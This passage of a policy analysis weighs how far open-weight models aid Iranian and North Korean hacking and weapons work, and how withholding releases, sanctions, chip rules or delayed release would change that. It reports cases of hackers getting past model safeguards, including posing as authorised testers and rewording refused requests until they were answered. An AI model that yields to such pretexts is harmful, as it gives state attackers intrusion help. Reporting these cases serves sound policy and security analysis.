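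AI could also change how intelligence agencies use those stolen documents. Suppose hackers steal 10,000 emails of 500 words each. One analyst reading 200 words a minute would need 417 hours, or about ten working weeks. V4-Flash, running on the server with four older AMD chips described earlier, could take in the same text in about 11 minutes. The model would miss some things and get others wrong, but an agency that could previously read only a sample of what it stole could now search all of it.

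An agency would want to do this analysis on its own machines because the text is secret. Kimsuky already had a program for it. If open release has given either country something important that closed services could not safely provide, intelligence analysis is a likely place for it, and outsiders would have almost no chance of seeing it.

### Whether AI still only speeds things up

The conclusion that AI created no new abilities depends partly on how broadly "ability" is defined. Almost any attack is "phishing" or "malware" if those categories are wide enough, so AI could transform how attacks are carried out without adding a new category. A stricter test is whether a group can now do something it could not have done before with the staff and time it had. Some of the IT workers pass this test, and so does the output of Explosive Media if its account is accurate, but none of the Iranian hacking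 cases clearly does.

Recorded Future's study also ends in June 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. No public report describes Iranian or North Korean hackers using an agent as capable as either.

Other groups have already given agents a larger role. TrendAI reports that an unknown group, possibly Chinese, used Claude Code to attack an organisation in Thailand. The hackers told the agent that they were running an authorised security test. It scanned the network, tried well-known exploits, collected passwords and tested them on other accounts. These are ordinary hacking steps, but a person no longer had to carry out each one.

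Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The theft is the closest thing to a test of the conclusion for North Korean hackers. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, but North Korea denies responsibility. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe the hackers may have used AI to research targets and trick employees, though nobody has confirmed this.

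Binance's own account of the hack describes mostly old methods (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool the hackers had tampered with. In September they invited one of his colleagues to interviews for a fake job and gave him a coding test that contained malware. They reached the systems of two wallet developers on 20 October and emptied the wallets nine days later.

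The speed of the final stage is weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script can move money just as fast. Sabin reports that Chainalysis found the money left in as little as 20 minutes, with transactions too frequent for a person to have approved each one. The record sum is also weak evidence of new ability, since how much thieves can take depends on how much the victim keeps within reach.

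In the one new step, the hackers got into the two developers' systems by using an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Hackers who take over a victim's AI don't need a model of their own, so neither open release nor a provider's ban on North Korean customers would have affected that step. As more companies give AI tools access to their internal systems, hackers will have more tools to take over.

"AI only speeds things up" is therefore a fair summary of most known hacking by both countries up to mid-2026, but it is much less certain for the end of the year. Speed alone would not explain a group known for simple phishing starting to find and exploit unknown software flaws, or ten people keeping up intrusions at hundreds of companies at once. Logs showing that an agent chose the next step after its operators got stuck would be even better evidence that AI adds more than speed. To show this for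 weapons, investigators would need wreckage containing working AI software, or design files showing that a model solved a problem the state's engineers had failed to solve.

Investigators may not get such logs even after a major attack. Binance's co-chief executive said the hackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces as they went.

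## What would change if capable models were not released openly

An engineer in Tehran who cannot download one company's model can usually download another's. If one developer stopped publishing its models, the loss to Iran or North Korea would therefore depend on who else still published theirs. In late 2026, the most important publishers of open models are Chinese.

### Who publishes the strongest open models, and why

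Two Chinese companies lead in hacking ability. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August after training it specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish strong general models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a wider range of abilities and found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, was probably the most capable open model at its release in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

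The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining why US firms use Chinese models. They concluded in a joint report on 20 November that the United States has no competitive open model at the price and performance businesses want. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and thought that replacing one could take six months.

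Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. The committees had to ask the companies directly, which no committee can do with an Iranian ministry that runs the same Qwen models.

The committees' Republican chairmen explain the free releases as a Chinese state strategy. They point out that China's government has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. They think the aim is to make foreign customers dependent and charge them later. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

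There is also a simpler commercial explanation. Many Western companies would not send customer data to China, but Airbnb can run Qwen on servers in the United States. A developer that is short of chips can also win users this way without paying for the computing they need. How long the releases last depends on which explanation is right. A government can fund them for as long as it sees a benefit, while a company that publishes to attract customers may stop once it has enough. Neither explanation involves Iran or North Korea, so both countries could lose their supply through a decision made for unrelated reasons.

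### The four cases and their assumptions

The estimates below assume that the best open model is about six months behind the best closed one, that the state has servers that can run a large model, and that its hackers can tolerate a foreign company reading some of their requests but its weapons laboratories cannot. The six-month gap is within the range AISI measured and close to the six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

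The second assumption is generous to North Korea. A group limited to the country's known graphics cards would lose only small models.

| What stops | Next-best route | Capability lost | Time lost | Secrecy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Western company's model | Another open model, probably Chinese | Almost none | None, unless the model would have led all open ones | None |
| All US open releases | Chinese open models | Very little | Weeks at most | None |
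| Chinese releases too, with no earlier downloads to fall back on | Closed accounts for hackers, and a private transfer from China for secret work | 9 to 33% of AI-assisted jobs for hackers; nearly all AI help for a laboratory that gets no transfer | None for hackers; a year or more if Iran trains its own model | High for hackers, who must use a provider's machines |
| All new releases, but old downloads remain | The old models, plus closed accounts | None at first, then more each month | Grows as the old models age | None for old abilities, high for new ones |

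### If one Western company withholds a model

If OpenAI had not published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Iran and North Korea could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. OpenAI's own tests found the leading Chinese models comparable. A single release helps these states only as far as it outperforms the next-best open model, and only until another publisher catches up. If a Western company had a model that everyone else needed two months to match, withholding it would delay these states by two months. Their use would remain just as secret, because they would run the substitute on the same machines.

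A specialised model such as Whisper, the speech recognition model that Genians found on Kimsuky's servers, can be harder to replace. If OpenAI had kept Whisper closed in 2022, a hacker who wanted to transcribe stolen phone calls privately might have had to use a worse program until somebody published a good one.

### If all US companies do

If every American company stopped releasing models openly, Iran and North Korea would rely on Chinese models, which are already the best open ones. The table's "weeks at most" allows for an occasional American model that briefly takes the lead.

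An American halt to open releases might have slowed Chinese developers in 2024, and through them Iran and North Korea. NTIA wrote that year that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed in other countries. It also cited evidence that leading Chinese laboratories had trained models of similar quality by following the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama. A halt would probably slow Chinese developers less now, since DeepSeek and others have published many methods of their own.

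Withholding American open models could also become a large loss for Iran and North Korea again. The House chairmen want a national effort to build such models, and if these overtake the Chinese ones, the two countries would lose more from withholding than they would today.

### If Chinese developers stop too

Chinese officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to consider limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the meetings said that the talks covered both open and closed models and that any limits might apply only to future models. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

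To find the full marginal effect of open release, we can first assume that the state has not already downloaded open models and that developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, publish nothing comparable. The state's hackers would then go back to using closed services under false names.

Suppose a hacking group has 100 jobs for an AI model, and that an open model would do all of them. On a closed service, 80 of the jobs look like ordinary programming, and the model refuses one in ten of those. The other 20 are openly malicious, and it refuses nine in ten, as Claude did in the Iranian malware case. The group also loses 9% of its time to bans (3 days in 33), as in the earlier example. It completes

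(80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1) × 30/33 ≈ 67 jobs

and so loses a third of its output.

A group that disguises its requests would lose much less. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and got what he wanted. A group that did as well would lose only the 9% to bans and nothing to refusals. It would also gain in capability, because the closed model would be about six months ahead of the open one it replaced.

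A weapons laboratory that won't use a foreign service has no such fallback. In the earlier examples, the missile project would take 100 weeks instead of 84, and the intelligence agency would go back to having analysts read its stolen emails. Both could avoid these losses if Beijing privately gave their government a model's weights. Beijing would know that they had the model but not what they asked it.

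Iran could instead train its own model. If its GPU farm had 500 H100-class chips, which is only a guess, the final training run for a model like V4-Flash would take about 175 days. Collecting data, testing designs and recovering from failed runs would probably push the total past a year for a team without experience at that scale. Distillation would not let Iran avoid this work, because it too would most likely start from a downloaded model.

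### If releases stop but the old models remain

If open releases stopped worldwide, a state such as Iran or North Korea would lose nothing on the first day, because nobody can recall a published model. A halt announced in advance might even prompt it to download every model it could.

The loss would grow as the new models it could no longer download improved. AISI's two estimates of how fast hacking ability grows, from the section on downloads, give a rough idea of the pace. If open models would otherwise have kept up with closed ones, the missing open model could handle tasks this many times as long as the best old one:

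| Time since releases stopped | If task length doubles every 8 months | If it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |

These ratios matter only for jobs that need the extra ability. A model that translates Hebrew newspapers well in 2026 will still do so in 2028, and a propaganda office may not need a newer one. Older models would also search stolen emails as well as before. The states would mainly lose ability on hard jobs, such as running a long intrusion without supervision.

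Models that have already been released can do real damage. The House Homeland Security Committee says that hackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, and cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Whoever was responsible would still have a tool of this kind if new releases stopped.

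If open release ended, state hackers would probably keep an old open model for secret material and use closed models for tasks it couldn't handle. A weapons laboratory would have to rely on the old model, which would fall further behind every year, or risk exposing its work by using a closed one. Ending open release would therefore restrain the most secret work most, though this would take a year or two.

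### What US law covers

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. It said open models could save foreign governments the expense of training their own models, leaving them more money to develop talent or other technologies, and could help them avoid some of the effect of American chip controls. But it said open models could also strengthen ties with allies, and countries that had American models to build on might use fewer models from hostile states.

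In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that an adversary would have no use for them.

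By the formula used earlier, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the rule's threshold. The rule would not have covered such a model even if an American company had trained it and kept it closed.

American companies could publish weights without a licence in 2026, though sources differ on the status of the rule controlling weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded it in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describe it as unenforced.

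Commerce used another power for its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was a letter telling one company that it needed a licence. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The order had lasted only 18 days, but in early July Mythos was still available only to trusted US organisations, so foreign users went without it mainly because access stayed limited.

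The United States briefly restricted models whose providers could log requests and ban users, but not models that nobody can monitor once they are downloaded. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that governments cannot contain a model's spread after publication. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models also leaves out open ones.

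### Why sanctions do not stop a download

Sanctions work by making it risky to sell to a target, pay it or ship it goods. Downloading an open model involves no sale, payment or shipment, so there is no bank or shipping company to put under pressure, and the publisher doesn't know who is copying the file. A hosting site can block Iranian internet addresses, but anyone with a VPN can get around the block, and a North Korean trader in China can copy the files onto a disk.

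US law also excludes some published material from export controls and sanctions. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The Berman Amendment, part of the law behind most US sanctions, stops the president from blocking "informational materials" such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a model and its answers arguably count as such materials. The essay links both exemptions to the free-speech protections in the US Constitution, so a law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge in court.

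US law constrains Chinese publishers even less. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it, but it still released GLM-5.3 worldwide. Treasury sanctions of the kind Scott Bessent mentioned would go further, because they could drive away Zhipu's American customers. That loss might persuade some Chinese companies to stop publishing if they do it mainly to win such customers, but sanctions would not end the releases if the companies publish because Beijing wants influence elsewhere.

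The measures under discussion in Congress could change which models American companies use, but Iran and North Korea could still download any of these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

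### Whether chip limits could slow the supply

The US government can also try to slow the companies that make open models. Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they cannot import the best ones. A BIS (2026) rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Those countries include China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for many American-owned buyers.

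Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

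A longer interval affects Iran and North Korea less than it may seem to. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the best closed one when it comes out. A state that uses only Moonshot's models then falls further behind until the next release. Its average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval:

with a release every 6 months: 5 + 3 = 8 months

with a release every 12 months: 5 + 6 = 11 months

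The state would lose three months on average if it used only this company's models, but it can also download models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If all four companies' models were equally good and their releases were evenly spaced, a new model would appear every six weeks before the slowdown and every three months after it. The average lag would rise by about three weeks, from 5.75 to 6.5 months.

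That calculation assumes that new models stay as close to the frontier as before, but with less computing power they would probably be further behind. The gap could reach nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). With four companies each releasing once a year, a nine-month gap at release would make the average lag 10.5 months, almost five months more than before the slowdown. Chip limits could therefore delay Iran and North Korea more than withholding American models would, but the delay would still be a matter of months. Chinese developers could also shorten it by using domestic chips or getting licences.

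A shortage of chips could even help states with little hardware, because it gives developers a reason to make smaller models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion weights, but GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion and, according to the company, performs as well as models three to four times its size. At half a byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights needs nineteen 80-gigabyte cards, and one with 750 billion needs five. If Chinese companies publish smaller models, Iran could run more copies on the same chips.

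The chip shortage might also change whether companies publish their models at all. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has a reason to let them run the model themselves, but it also has fewer models to sell and may decide to keep the best one closed. The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell which effect will be stronger.

### Holding back dangerous abilities

Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models with hacking skills near the best available. They can argue that a mistaken open release is permanent. A closed developer can repair a broken safeguard, but nobody can repair copies that North Korea already has. Papadatos adds that attackers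 adapt faster than their victims, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

Anthropic has some evidence that restricting access to a model helps. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and none worked against the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at the time.

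The defenders had this head start because Anthropic was ahead of everyone else. Withholding a model gives defenders time only until another company has one as good, so it gives them none if rivals' open models already match it, as in the first case above. The argument for withholding is therefore strong for leading American companies that might one day publish their best models, and weak for those whose open models trail China's. It would hold for open models in general only if Chinese developers also agreed to withhold theirs.

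### What defenders and allies would lose

Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, argues that defenders need open models too, and that the systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Refusals by closed models strengthen his case. Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its test, and a hospital's security team might get the same refusals when it examines its own systems.

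Allies also worry about losing access to American models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June, companies in friendly countries lost it too. A government that had built a service on a downloaded model could have kept that service running. NTIA listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively support open models. If American companies stopped releasing open models, these countries would have to choose between closed American services and open Chinese models.

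The best reply is that a provider can check who its customers are. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders it trusted, whereas an openly released model is available to hospitals and Kimsuky alike. Papadatos also says Delangue overstates the benefits. But checking customers works best for large organisations that a provider already knows. A small hospital in Manila is less likely to be given access, but it could download GLM-5.3 today.

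### Whether Chinese releases have settled the matter

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Just Security's argument that an American halt would push the world towards Chinese models supports this view. Uren thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing government and company networks.

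That is good advice under any policy, because North Korea will keep the models it has. It is also right about American releases at the end of 2026, which add very little to what these states can already download. But this holds only for abilities that somebody has already published. No open model could break into AISI's hardest network in early December, and the table for the fourth case shows how large the gap between old and new models could become in a year or two. Beijing's talks with its own developers show that Chinese releases are not guaranteed.

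Uren's best example is better evidence that closed models' safeguards are weak than for his conclusion that open models have made those safeguards pointless. The hacker in Addis Ababa did all his work with closed models, although Uren believes he could now do the same with a local version of Qwen.

### Release in tiers or after a delay

Some developers and lawyers want something between full release and none. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks before it published the weights. Chinese legal experts have proposed a more permanent system in a journal of the country's Supreme People's Court, The Straits Times reported. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or not be released at all.

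Delaying open release would let defenders use a new model first, find the flaws it can exploit and fix them before attackers get it, without anyone giving up open models for good. How well this works depends on how long the fixes take. Suppose a software company needs 60 days to fix a flaw and its customers need 30 more to install the update. With a two-week delay, attackers would get the model before the fix was ready. A six-month delay would protect customers from every flaw that defenders found in the first three months.

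All the leading publishers would also have to wait the same length of time. If Zhipu waited six months and Moonshot did not, Iran and North Korea would download Moonshot's model. Zhipu would lose users to Moonshot in the meantime, which gives each company a reason to keep its own delay short.

A delay also protects only against attacks that someone can prepare for. Software companies can repair flaws before a model comes out, but no equivalent repair protects against better propaganda, a surveillance system or a missile guidance program. For those uses, a six-month delay gives the state the same help six months later. Only the top tier in the Chinese proposal would withhold models for longer, and Beijing would decide which models belonged in that tier and whether a friendly government could have them anyway.
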